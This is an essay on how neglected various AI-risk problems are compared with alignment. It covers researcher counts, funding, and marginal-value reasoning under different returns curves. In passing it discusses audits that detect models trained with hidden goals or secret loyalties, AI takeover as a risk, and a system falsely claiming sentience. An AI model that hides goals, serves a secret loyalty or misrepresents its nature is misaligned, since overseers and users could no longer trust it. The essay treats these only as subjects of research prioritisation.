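| AI misuse | 21 to 260, without biosecurity | No count | $1B to $2B, engineered pandemics only | McAleese, 2025; Glass.ai, 2026 | 2 to 27 | Unknown |

Six of the eight problems have no head count that includes researchers in neighbouring fields, so any claim that they are neglected even by that broader measure is based on an impression.

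The counts also come from different years. The guess that long-term space governance had at most one full-time researcher is probably from 2022, when McAleese put all of technical AI safety at 300 FTEs. With one researcher, the ratio of alignment to space governance that year was at most about 300 to one. Comparing that one researcher with the 2026 count for alignment nearly doubles the ratio.

The choice of categories matters most for space governance. Alignment is 575 times as large as the narrow field, which has one FTE, but only 1.3 times as large as the broad one, which has 450 people. By comparison, plausible estimates for alignment itself range from just under 400 people to about 1,000, a factor of two and a half. The 450 also have other duties, and 80,000 Hours warns that people who go into policy or diplomacy to influence space law will probably spend much of their time on unrelated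 work. If we guess that the 450 spend half their time on space, they amount to 225 FTEs, and alignment is 2.6 times as large.

The result also depends on how finely people divide a subject. In 2013, the charity evaluator GiveWell defined a cause as a set of problems such that people working on them are likely to interact and need overlapping knowledge. The forum post *Space governance is not a cause area* argues that almost anything could qualify, even human resources if a cause is just a set of skills.

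Agent foundations, the theory of how systems have goals and act on them, would also qualify. The active organisations McAleese puts in that category have eight FTEs in total, fewer than the low estimate for digital minds. So one part of alignment may be more neglected than digital minds, even though alignment as a whole is at least nine times larger. Combining problems makes them look less neglected. The seven problems other than misuse have 59 to 247 FTEs in total, and alignment is only two to ten times as large.

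### Organisations that fit several categories

McAleese wasn't trying to separate alignment from other problems, so his technical and non-technical lists need re-sorting for this comparison.

| Organisation | McAleese's list | FTEs | Closest problem here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | Non-technical | 8 | Several, including concentration of power and space |
| AI Objectives Institute | Non-technical | 16 | Epistemic disruption |
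| Cosmos Institute | Non-technical | 5 | Epistemic disruption |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Non-technical | 5 | Extreme suffering |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | Technical | 5 | Gradual disempowerment |
| Formation Research | Technical | 2 | Value lock-in, more recently concentration of power |
| Epoch AI | Both | 5 technical, 20 non-technical | None in particular |
| Eleos AI | Neither | – | Digital minds |

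The first six have 41 FTEs, under 4% of the people on the two lists. Treating McAleese's total of 1,100 as the size of the alignment field counts these 41 toward alignment instead of the non-alignment problems. The error barely changes the estimate for alignment, but it can greatly change the estimate for a small field. For example, the estimate for epistemic disruption counted one to three people at the AI Objectives Institute, whereas McAleese counts 16. Using his figure and adding the Cosmos Institute's own staff raises that estimate from 23–113 FTEs to 43–131. Alignment then has 4–13 times as many FTEs as epistemic disruption, down from 5–25 times. Both new figures assume that all 21 people at the two institutes work on epistemic disruption.

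ACS appears twice in the combined table, because its five FTEs are part of the alignment total and half of them also make up the entire low estimate for gradual disempowerment. Epoch AI is hard to place because McAleese labels its work as forecasting on both lists, and a forecast of AI progress is about equally useful for every problem here. The Center on Long-Term Risk could go in a third category, space governance, since 80,000 Hours names it among the research organisations interested in that problem.

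After removing the four non-technical organisations in the table, 455 non-technical FTEs remain. They include 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Rules for AI companies can reduce several risks at once, so where these people go has a large effect on the comparison. With alignment at its 2025 level of 476 FTEs, the results for concentration of power are:

- Leaving the 455 out makes alignment 14 to 73 times as large.
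- Adding all of them to alignment makes it 27 to 143 times as large.
- Adding a tenth of them to concentration of power, and leaving out the rest, makes alignment 6 to 9 times as large.

The tenth is a guess, but 80,000 Hours includes transparency rules and whistleblower protection among the ways to reduce this risk. McAleese's list includes a five-person organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

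Even a single institute can be hard to count. In the discussion of McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), the suggested figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was 5, although the centre had 21 research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere. A commenter noticed that one of the five people on the centre's relevant page was already counted at another institute. McAleese's 2025 list gives the centre 25 FTEs, but someone who works there commented on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI, which would make about six. McAleese accepted that he may have overestimated some of the mixed organisations.

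### Work with two purposes

Suppose a ten-person team audits AI models for secret loyalties. Finding that a company has trained a model to serve its chief executive may prevent a power grab. The same tests might reveal that a model has picked up a goal nobody intended. 80,000 Hours says alignment audits reduce both risks because they make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives.

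If neither total includes the team yet, there are three ways to add it.

| Rule | Alignment, FTE | Concentration of power, FTE | Alignment's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count the team in full for both | 585 | 16.5 to 45 | 13 to 35 times |
| Split it evenly | 580 | 11.5 to 40 | 15 to 50 times |
| Main purpose, if that is concentration of power | 575 | 16.5 to 45 | 13 to 35 times |
| Main purpose, if that is alignment | 585 | 6.5 to 35 | 17 to 90 times |

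The main-purpose rule is the easiest to apply, but the result depends on who chooses the label. A team would describe its purpose differently to a fund for work on concentration of power than to an alignment fund. Splitting the team between the two problems keeps the overall total correct, but it implies that each problem gets half of every audit, when both may benefit from all of it. Counting the whole team under each problem is better for judging how much work that problem receives, though adding the two problems together then counts the ten people twice. An overall total should include them only once.

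Because alignment has so many more researchers, a small overlap can greatly change the count for the other field. If 5% of alignment researchers, about 29 FTEs, did work that also protected against power grabs, counting them for both problems would raise the low estimate for concentration of power from 6.5 FTEs to about 35 without anyone changing jobs. Alignment would then have 16 times as many FTEs as concentration of power, down from 88 times.

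The non-alignment problems also overlap with one another. 80,000 Hours recommends AI tools that help people reason and coordinate as a defence against concentration of power, so someone building an AI forecaster could count towards both that problem and epistemic disruption. Qureshi adds that such tools could also help a group seize power if only that group had them, but a head count includes the builder either way. Gradual disempowerment and concentration of power overlap as well, though not completely. 80,000 Hours notes that gradual disempowerment includes outcomes in which every human loses power, while concentration of power always leaves somebody in charge and can happen suddenly.

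### How strictly to count

Hilton, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of existential risks from AI, estimated that about 300 people were working directly on reducing them, with a 90% confidence interval of about 100 to 1,500. When a reader asked why the number was so low, he explained that he had counted strictly, leaving out people still training for the field and his own time writing the profile. He wasn't sure whether to include the operations staff of AI safety organisations, but thought such doubts mattered less than errors in the data.

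Hilton thought about two-thirds of the 300 did technical research, or about 200. McAleese's figure for technical AI safety in the same year was 300 FTEs, 50% more. Hilton's interval is wide enough that neither figure is obviously wrong.

Excluding newcomers to the field from both counts would hardly change the ratio of alignment to epistemic disruption researchers. Leaving out the 60 FTEs at MATS and similar training groups would reduce the 2025 alignment count by 13%, and leaving out the Future of Life Foundation's fellows would reduce the low estimate for epistemic disruption by about 9%.

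Much larger errors come from defining the category strictly on only one side of the comparison. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one reader compared the field with the number of people working on climate change. Another objected that this figure relied on a government definition of "green jobs" that wasn't about research. Comparing AI safety researchers with everyone who installs solar panels would exaggerate the gap between the two fields.

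The 80,000 Hours career guide comes closest to a published comparison that uses one standard. It gives 1,000 people for alignment and control and tens for many other AI risks. If "tens" means 20 to 90, alignment has 11 to 50 times as many people. The guide doesn't explain its method, so the accuracy of the comparison depends on the writer's knowledge of the field. Todd has also said that the number working on misalignment is in the "thousands rather than tens of thousands". With 2,000 people, alignment would have 22 to 100 times as many.

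Counts of researchers also depend on how people label their work. McAleese's lists miss people who do alignment research under another name. Counts can also overstate a field's growth if its label spreads faster than the work. McAleese found 45 researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, but some of them had probably just added the tag to work they were already doing.

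The smaller problems, by contrast, probably look more neglected than they are when work is counted by label. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* came out only in 2025, so an economist who had already spent years on the same question would have had no reason to use that phrase. A space lawyer who studies how AI might claim an asteroid will probably still be listed under space law.

### Missing grants and part-time academics

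80,000 Hours knew of private money for work on concentration of power but gave no amount. Leaving it out makes alignment's lead in funding look too large, because the alignment total already includes an estimate of AI companies' undisclosed spending. If private grants paid for ten more people at Forethought's average cost of $317,000 per person, spending on concentration of power would rise from $0.65–11 million to about $4–14 million. Alignment's low total of $235 million would then be about 17–60 times as large, down from 21–360 times.

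Both counts leave out part-time academics. This probably exaggerates the gap between alignment and the smallest problems, whose counts would likely grow by a larger proportion if these academics were included. About 33 academics working one day a week would double the low estimate for concentration of power, whereas doubling the alignment estimate would take 575 more FTEs. Some commenters think McAleese may have missed half the technical field, so alignment could be undercounted by that much, but 33 law or politics scholars seem easier to find than 575 more alignment FTEs.

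Counts of funding and researchers may miss some useful effort. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk of concentrated power in mind in whatever job they have, instead of working on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could backfire. A head count would leave out a policy adviser who does this and removes a dangerous clause from a government contract.

Research by AI agents and part-time safety work at the AI companies are missing too, and including either would probably increase alignment's lead.

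### A count that others could repeat

A better count would mostly need clearer rules.

1. Choose one date for every problem, including alignment.
2. Define each problem in a sentence, with an example of work that counts and one that doesn't. For space, a paper on who may own other star systems could count, and a paper on satellite debris might not.
3. List people by name and ask them how much of their time goes to each problem. Use organisations' websites only for those who don't reply.
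4. Count work with two purposes in full for both problems, but only once in the overall total.
5. Apply the same rule to trainees, grant-makers and operations staff on both sides.
6. Have two people sort the same sample independently, and publish how often they disagree.
7. Give a narrow and a broad figure for each problem, with separate figures for money paid out and money promised.

Excluding misuse, the non-alignment problems have at most about 250 FTEs in total, so contacting everyone on those lists is feasible. Contacting everyone who works on alignment would take longer, and the AI companies might refuse to help, as they did when a Bloomberg columnist asked for their numbers.

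### Which comparisons hold up

One way to test the existing estimates is to divide a low count for alignment, 400 FTEs, by a generous count for each other problem. The count for digital minds includes a tenth of interpretability research. The count for concentration of power adds a tenth of the remaining governance staff and 5% of the 400 alignment researchers. The count for epistemic disruption adds 24 FTEs of persuasion research to the re-sorted total, and the count for gradual disempowerment adds 30 FTEs of economists. The count for extreme suffering includes all of the "fewer than 50" people as full-time.

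| Problem | Generous count, FTE | Alignment's smallest lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value lock-in | 2 | 200 times |
| Space beyond the Solar System | 6.3 | 63 times |
| Gradual disempowerment | 45 | 9 times |
| Extreme suffering | 50 | 8 times |
| Digital minds | 73 | 5 times |
| Concentration of power | 101 | 4 times |
| Epistemic disruption | 155 | 2.6 times |
| AI misuse, without biosecurity | 260 | 1.5 times |
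| Space governance as a whole | 450 | 0.9 times |

Alignment's lead over each of the first four problems is at least eightfold, even on assumptions chosen to shrink it. The generous counts for these problems still assume that only a fraction of the work in neighbouring fields is relevant, so they could be too low if, for example, more of economists' work is relevant than assumed.

We can safely say that several times as many people work on alignment as on digital minds or on concentration of power, but not that a hundred times as many do. For epistemic disruption, the ratio depends too much on which forecasting and persuasion researchers are counted to say even that alignment has several times as many people. That claim is false for space governance as a whole, and for misuse if biosecurity is included. 80,000 Hours puts total spending on reducing the chance of worst-case pandemics at "probably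 under $10 billion" a year, and even the narrower estimate in the combined table is about as large as the high total for alignment.

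## What the counts imply about one more person or dollar

Someone choosing between alignment and another problem needs to know the marginal value of each, meaning the good that one more person or dollar would do on top of the existing effort. Written as fractions, the three factors that 80,000 Hours multiplies to estimate it are:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
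- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

The share of the problem solved is at the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources also cancels, which leaves good done ÷ extra person, or good done ÷ extra dollar when the resource is money.

Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, doubling the workforce would solve 10% of it, and 50 people work on it now. One more person increases the workforce by 2%, which solves about 0.2% of the problem and does about 2 units of good. If 500 people already worked on it, one more person would do only about 0.2 units of good.

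The formula is true by definition, because the units cancel. The example also assumed that tractability stays the same as a field grows, so that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, whether from 50 people to 100 or from 500 to 1,000. A head count can show where one more person would do the most good only if returns are roughly logarithmic in this way.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

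Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also devised the quantitative version of the formula, gives the main defence of the assumption in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015). He considers areas such as research fields, which contain many different one-off problems. He assumes that the costs of these problems vary enormously, that their benefits vary less, and that people work on the best and cheapest ones first.

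Suppose a field has ten questions that take one person-year each, ten that take two, ten that take four and ten that take eight. Researchers who start with the quickest will have answered 10 questions after 10 person-years, 20 after 30, 30 after 70 and 40 after 150. Each new batch of ten takes more work than all the earlier batches combined, so the field has to more than double its total effort to answer the next ten.

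A similar argument works for a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 person-years, and every doubling within that range is equally likely to bring the solution. The hundredth person-year has only about a 0.1% chance of being the one that solves it. If people knew the problem took exactly 100 person-years, the hundredth would be certain to solve it. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that treating the difficulty as known can greatly overstate the value of joining in, and gives open questions in alignment as a possible example.

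Some evidence suggests that real fields behave like this. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady pace while resources for science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly in a straight line while spending grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt accepts that other causes could explain the drug figures, and he calls his law a first approximation.

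With logarithmic returns, the total good done is:

scale × tractability × log₂(resources) + a constant

The slope of this curve is the marginal value:

1.44 × scale × tractability ÷ resources

The 1.44 appears because the formula defines tractability by the effect of doubling resources, and the first few people in a doubling achieve more than the last few. In the example with 50 people, it raises the answer from 2 units to 2.9. But it is the same for every problem, so it doesn't affect how they compare. If two problems are also equally tractable, their relative marginal values depend only on each problem's scale divided by its resources.

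### Alignment against concentration of power

Take 600 people on alignment and 36 on AI-enabled concentration of power. These are round figures close to the 2026 estimates, although 36 is at the top of the range for concentration of power. If the two problems are equal in scale and tractability, one more person on concentration of power is worth this many times as much as one more on alignment:

600 ÷ 36 = 16.7

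This factor depends on the shape of the curve. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. If progress grows with the square root of resources, marginal value falls in proportion to the square root as well, and the factor shrinks to √16.7, or 4.1. (Nobody knows how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.)

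*Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that in 2021 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used an even flatter curve, with an exponent of 0.375, to model returns at the charity evaluator GiveWell. That exponent would make the factor 16.7 to the power of 0.375, or 2.9. The model concerned GiveWell's grants and needn't hold for a research field. The foundation has since said that it tends to treat returns to grant-making as logarithmic by default.

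Alignment must be 16.7 times as important as concentration of power to offset the smaller field's advantage under logarithmic returns, or 4.1 times under square-root returns. Greater tractability can make up part of that factor. If alignment were five times as large in scale and twice as tractable, for a combined factor of ten, one more person would still do 1.7 times as much good on concentration of power under logarithmic returns, but 2.4 times as much on alignment under square-root returns. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a factor of 16.7 is about 2.4 points, and 80,000 Hours regards even a three-point gap as closer to a tie.

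The same calculation works for the other problems. The leads below range from alignment's smallest, calculated from the generous counts for the other problems, to its largest, from the lowest narrow counts.

| Problem | Alignment's lead in people, and the advantage it needs under logarithmic returns | Advantage it needs under square-root returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital minds | 5 to 29 times | 2.2 to 5.4 times |
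| Concentration of power | 4 to 88 times | 2 to 9.4 times |
| Space beyond the Solar System | 63 to 520 times | 7.9 to 23 times |
| Epistemic disruption | 2.6 to 25 times | 1.6 to 5 times |
| Gradual disempowerment | 9 to 230 times | 3 to 15 times |
| Value lock-in | 200 times or more | 14 times or more |
| Extreme suffering | 8 to 96 times | 2.8 to 9.8 times |
| AI misuse, without biosecurity | 1.5 to 27 times | 1.2 to 5.2 times |

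Published risk estimates give a rough idea of whether alignment could have advantages this large. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at 5%. It puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism, the clearest case of lock-in, at about 0.3%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, alignment is about 17 times as large in scale. Suppose alignment also has 200 times as many people. Under logarithmic returns, one more person on lock-in would then do about 12 times as much good as one more on alignment. Under square-root returns, alignment would come out slightly ahead.

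This comparison is crude, since the survey covered extremely bad outcomes from any cause, and 80,000 Hours' figure already assumes that armies and democratic institutions resist. Still, a large difference in scale doesn't determine where one more person would help most when the difference in head count is even larger.

### Very small fields

The low count for value lock-in is zero, so the logarithmic rule gives an infinite marginal value. That can't be right, so the rule must fail somewhere before a field gets that small. It already looks doubtful for long-term space governance, which has a count of one. If space governance and alignment were equal in scale and tractability, the rule implies that a second person in space governance would do as much good as 575 new alignment researchers. If that is hard to believe, there is reason to be wary of the factor of 16.7 too, because it comes from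 the same rule.

Cotton-Barratt says the theory breaks down at the start and the end of a field. Early returns may be higher than the logarithmic curve predicts, because the first few people can take very good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. An early paper that names a problem may also draw in dozens of people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

Returns can also start very low and then rise. A post from the Global Priorities Project describes a task that combines an unknown part with a long, predictable one. If the predictable part alone takes 1,000 units of work, the first 999 can't finish the task, however easy the unknown part turns out to be. For example, when COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but going from $1 million to $2 million would hardly have helped, because making and distributing doses for billions of people costs far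 more.

Some of the smaller problems probably have thresholds of this kind. Suppose that finding secret loyalties in AI models takes a team of ten, including engineers, a lawyer and someone whom the AI companies trust with access. The third person to join may find nothing. Their work is necessary if seven more people join, but mostly wasted if nobody does. The value of joining early therefore depends on how likely others are to join, which a head count doesn't measure.

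A field can also be so small that it has no organisation for newcomers to join or fund. Someone who looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors couldn't find any organisation working on it, and concluded that it wasn't yet an area for giving. Donors could have funded a new one, but it was unclear how quickly it could be started.

Some of these effects raise the estimate and others lower it, so they don't justify replacing 16.7 with a smaller number for every small field. But they make the estimate less reliable for a field of two people than for one of fifty. Digital minds, with 20 to 61 FTEs, already has conferences, fellowships and several employers, so a newcomer there is more likely to find useful work than someone joining value lock-in.

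### Why a field is small

A field may also be small because informed people looked at it and decided they couldn't do much. In that case the low count is evidence of low tractability, and the example's assumption that the two problems were equally tractable is wrong.

If work on concentration of power had a 50% chance of being hopeless and were otherwise exactly as tractable as alignment, the factor of 16.7 would fall by half, to 8.3. The chance of hopelessness would have to be 94% to cancel the factor completely, or 76% if the starting factor were 4.1. Few people who have studied concentration of power seem to be that pessimistic. 80,000 Hours says it's hard to tell how tractable the problem is because so few people have tried anything, but it already considers some measures quite tractable, such as alignment audits and better security inside AI companies.

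For other problems, the pessimistic explanation has more support. Formation Research's founder stopped working on lock-in to pursue a question he could test, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that gradual disempowerment may have no good solutions.

But people also neglect problems for reasons unrelated to how solvable they are. 80,000 Hours writes that digital minds has few major funders partly because the field is new and partly because it concerns beings that aren't human, so work on it attracts little commercial or political interest. Problems that mainly affect future generations also attract little of this interest, since those generations can't vote or buy things.

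Informed people can be wrong too. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and some of the people who had taken up the problem by then now lead the field. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because people remember the neglected problems that became important and forget those that stayed obscure. Asking specialists why they don't work on a problem is more informative. "Nobody would fund it" and "I tried for a year and got nowhere" should lead to very different estimates of what another person or dollar would achieve.

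In a 2022 post listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Tractability* page, Thomas Kwa argues more generally that the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range. He starts from a typical problem, where doubling the resources solves 10%. For a problem ten times harder, a doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% would take about ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the resources. Most problems that people can solve at all seem easier than that. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times easier than the typical one, and few problems that easy are both large and still unsolved. In similar examples from 80,000 Hours, a doubling might reduce the damage from an easy problem by 10% to 100% and from a slow one by 1%.

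On this view, concentration of power could be 16.7 times less tractable than alignment only if the two were near opposite ends of the range. If doubling the alignment field solved 40% of the alignment problem, doubling the field working on concentration of power would have to solve only 2.4% of its problem. That's possible, but it would be surprising because some of the work is so similar. For example, the same audits can test for hidden goals and hidden loyalties.

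Critics of the argument doubt that it covers the most speculative problems. One thought that attempts to influence human culture over the very long term could vary in tractability by a factor of a million or more, because there's so little feedback about what works. The profile of digital minds gives a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 that today's efforts have good effects lasting thousands or millions of years, although its author thinks the work could still compare well with some efforts to reduce existential risks.

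Kwa excludes problems that nobody knows how to approach and problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. Several of the smaller problems here might fit one of these exceptions, so the hundredfold limit is most convincing for the larger and better understood ones.

Another commenter pointed out that some interventions, particularly in AI governance, could be about as likely to do harm as good. A scale of tractability from low to high leaves out this possibility, because even a low rating implies that extra work helps a little. If work on a problem makes things worse, neglectedness is a reason to be more careful, since one person could do a lot of damage in a field with few other people.

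How a problem is defined also matters. Defining concentration of power as "AI-enabled coups" makes it smaller in scale but probably more tractable. The two changes should cancel when multiplied, unless someone takes the scale from the broad definition and the tractability from the narrow one, or counts only the people who work on coups.

### Effort still to come

The calculation so far includes only the people working now. For a question that researchers need to answer once, such as whether a treaty could govern other star systems, work in later years also matters. If nobody does the work today, someone may do it in 2029. Cotton-Barratt therefore compares what would happen with and without an extra investment.

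He gives medical research as an example. Suppose that spending grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months every decade. Under logarithmic returns, each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months. The benefit of a one-off 3% addition shrinks over time. Once the total has doubled, the same addition is 1.5% of it and puts people about 0.3 months ahead of where they would have been.

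For the AGI transition, one can compare the total work each problem will have received by the time decisions become final. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment will receive 5,000 person-years and concentration of power 1,000. The factor is then 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5 under logarithmic returns and 2.2 under square-root returns.

The lower factor depends on the smaller field growing much faster. If both fields grew at the same rate, the factor would stay at 16.7. At 21% growth a year, 600 alignment researchers would complete 5,000 person-years in a little over five years. For the 36 people working on concentration of power to complete 1,000 person-years in the same period, their field would have to grow by about 80% a year. That would be extraordinary for a mature field but is conceivable for one this small, given that a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving has said they want several hundred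 people doing useful work on the problem by 2027.

The time left before AGI also matters. With the same growth rates, alignment would have received 13 times as much total work as concentration of power after two years, but about six times as much after five. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore give more weight to today's head counts. They should also expect less from work that takes years to produce results, such as negotiating a treaty or training a new generation of lawyers.

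Digital minds is the clearest case of a problem that might not stay neglected. Advanced AI may do the research better than people. 80,000 Hours also argues that interest in the welfare of AI systems may grow once they are widespread, and that systems advanced enough to matter morally may be able to speak up for themselves.

80,000 Hours thinks interest in how we treat AI systems may not surge. As AI spreads, people may worry more about what it does to them than about how they treat it, just as most people didn't move to protect farm animals as factory farming grew. Developers may train systems not to claim sentience, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT, or a system may claim it falsely. So there is still a case for starting early, but if interest does surge, a person who joins the field in 2026 will have much less effect on the total than today's count suggests.

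Early entrants also contribute more than their own person-years. A researcher who writes the first good textbook or trains ten students may bring the whole field forward by a year. The calculation with 5,000 and 1,000 person-years leaves this out because it treats the future size of each field as fixed, so it may understate the value of joining a small field, especially for someone who is good at recruiting.

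### Money, people and posts

The formula gives separate marginal values for people and money, which can differ greatly. Alignment has 16 to 88 times as many people as concentration of power, but at least 21 to 360 times as much money. Taken literally, this favors concentration of power over alignment even more strongly for an extra dollar than for an extra person. But extra money is useful only if someone can use it, and people who need a salary can do little without funding.

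Whether money or people are scarcer can change quickly. In 2021, 80,000 Hours published a rough estimate that the funds committed to effective altruism had grown by 37% a year since 2015, to about $46 billion, while the number of committed people had grown by 10% to 20% a year from 2018 to 2020. Its author concluded that the movement was probably short of people who could run big projects, evaluate grants or find good ways to spend large sums. A large part of the new money belonged to the founders of FTX, which collapsed in 2022.

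Digital minds has changed in the other direction. 80,000 Hours wrote its profile when the field had few, if any, major funders, and suggested that people with high salaries could help by donating. By 2026 Longview Philanthropy had described the small number of people in the field as the main bottleneck. A donor who followed the older advice might now be paying for projects that Longview would have funded anyway, while someone able to lead a research group could be extremely useful.

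Suppose a field has 30 people and three vacancies, and 40 qualified people apply. One more applicant adds almost nothing, because if she gets a post, someone nearly as good doesn't. Under the formula, hiring her would still count as increasing the field by a thirtieth. If she starts an organisation and persuades a funder to pay for ten new posts, she increases it by a third. Small fields need founders and experienced managers more than they need junior researchers, but few people can do those jobs, and those who can may already be running alignment organisations.

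80,000 Hours currently puts loss of control over AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics at the top of its list of pressing problems, and calls them nearly tied. Yet it advises most people against direct work on concentration of power, because there are few jobs and it isn't confident enough in any intervention to recommend it to large numbers of people.

It also worries that this work could backfire:

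- Publicity could give ambitious people ideas, or convince rivals that everyone else is already trying to seize power.
- People who stand to gain from concentrated power could organise against the safeguards.
- A safeguard against one group could help another, as when stronger government oversight of AI companies makes a grab for power by officials easier.

For these reasons 80,000 Hours prefers work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, to detailed descriptions of how someone might seize power. It also says that working on the problem is likely to be the best option for someone well placed to help. Its advice is mostly about who should join and when, so one more person with the right fit could still be very valuable.

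The near tie is puzzling if one takes the formula literally. On 80,000 Hours' own counts, alignment has roughly 11 to 50 times as many people, so for the two to be nearly tied after counting neglectedness, alignment must be ahead by the same factor on scale and tractability combined. But the ranking may well come from overall judgement rather than this calculation. It may also reflect the worry about backfiring, which the three factors don't cover well.

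Skills can matter as much as any of this. 80,000 Hours says that an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem is better than a mediocre one on a top problem, and that a great economist shouldn't retrain as a biologist. An interpretability researcher who would be 20 times as productive in her own field as in constitutional law should stay in interpretability, even if the factor of 16.7 is exactly right. Given the same numbers, a constitutional lawyer should work on constitutional law.

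### How much should stay on alignment

Many people would keep most resources on alignment. There is a good case for this even without the full "all or nothing" view, because a takeover could undo progress on every other problem. Alignment also has more established research projects and employers, so it can probably use more people this year than a field with only six people in it.

Work against concentration of power could make misalignment more likely. If only one company developed advanced AI, it would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them build weapons. Breaking up that monopoly might renew the pressure to cut corners. 80,000 Hours replies that competing to become the sole developer could also encourage reckless behaviour, and it is unsure about the net effect.

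In a debate about digital minds, one participant objected to leaving the welfare of AI systems to superintelligent advisers. He argued that within a few decades AI might be so deeply involved in people's relationships that this involvement would be hard to reverse. He also expected AI advisers to be good at working out what follows from people's assumptions but less helpful in choosing the right ones.

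Another participant objected that nobody had a concrete account of how work on digital minds would improve the long-term future. The first participant replied that alignment researchers didn't have a detailed story of how AI would cause a catastrophe either, and that preparation was still worthwhile. The second answered that this was a reason to be less confident about alignment too. A standard of evidence strict enough to exclude the small problems might also exclude much alignment work.

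80,000 Hours accepts that attention to AI welfare could distract people from preventing an AI catastrophe. But it thinks the world could do more about both, and that people are more likely to undervalue the interests of digital minds than their own.

Someone who accepts the whole case for alignment may still want the next person to work on another problem. The case concerns how much each problem should get in total, while marginal value is the good that one more person or dollar would do. If returns are logarithmic, the best split gives each problem people in proportion to its scale times its tractability, because only then would one more person do equal good on any of them.

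Suppose that 636 people work on either alignment or concentration of power, split 600 to 36 as now, and that alignment is five times as important and equally tractable. The best split is then five to one, or 530 people on alignment and 106 on concentration of power. About 70 people should therefore move from alignment to concentration of power, which would leave alignment with 83% of the total. The present split would be right only if alignment were 16.7 times as important.

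If returns grow with the square root of the number of researchers, the best split is proportional to the square of each problem's importance. If alignment is five times as important as concentration of power, it should have 25 times as many people, about 612 to 24, so roughly 12 people should move from concentration of power to alignment. Two people who agree on the head counts and on the importance of both problems could still disagree about which way researchers should move if they assume different returns curves.

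The same reasoning applies to the seven non-alignment problems other than misuse. Together they have 59 to 247 FTEs, against 575 for alignment. Under logarithmic returns, that split is right if their combined scale multiplied by tractability is 10% to 43% of alignment's, depending on which FTE count is correct. If the seven together matter as much as alignment and are as tractable, they should grow until they have as many people as alignment does, but if their scale multiplied by tractability is only a twentieth of alignment's, they are already overstaffed, even though each looks neglected beside it.
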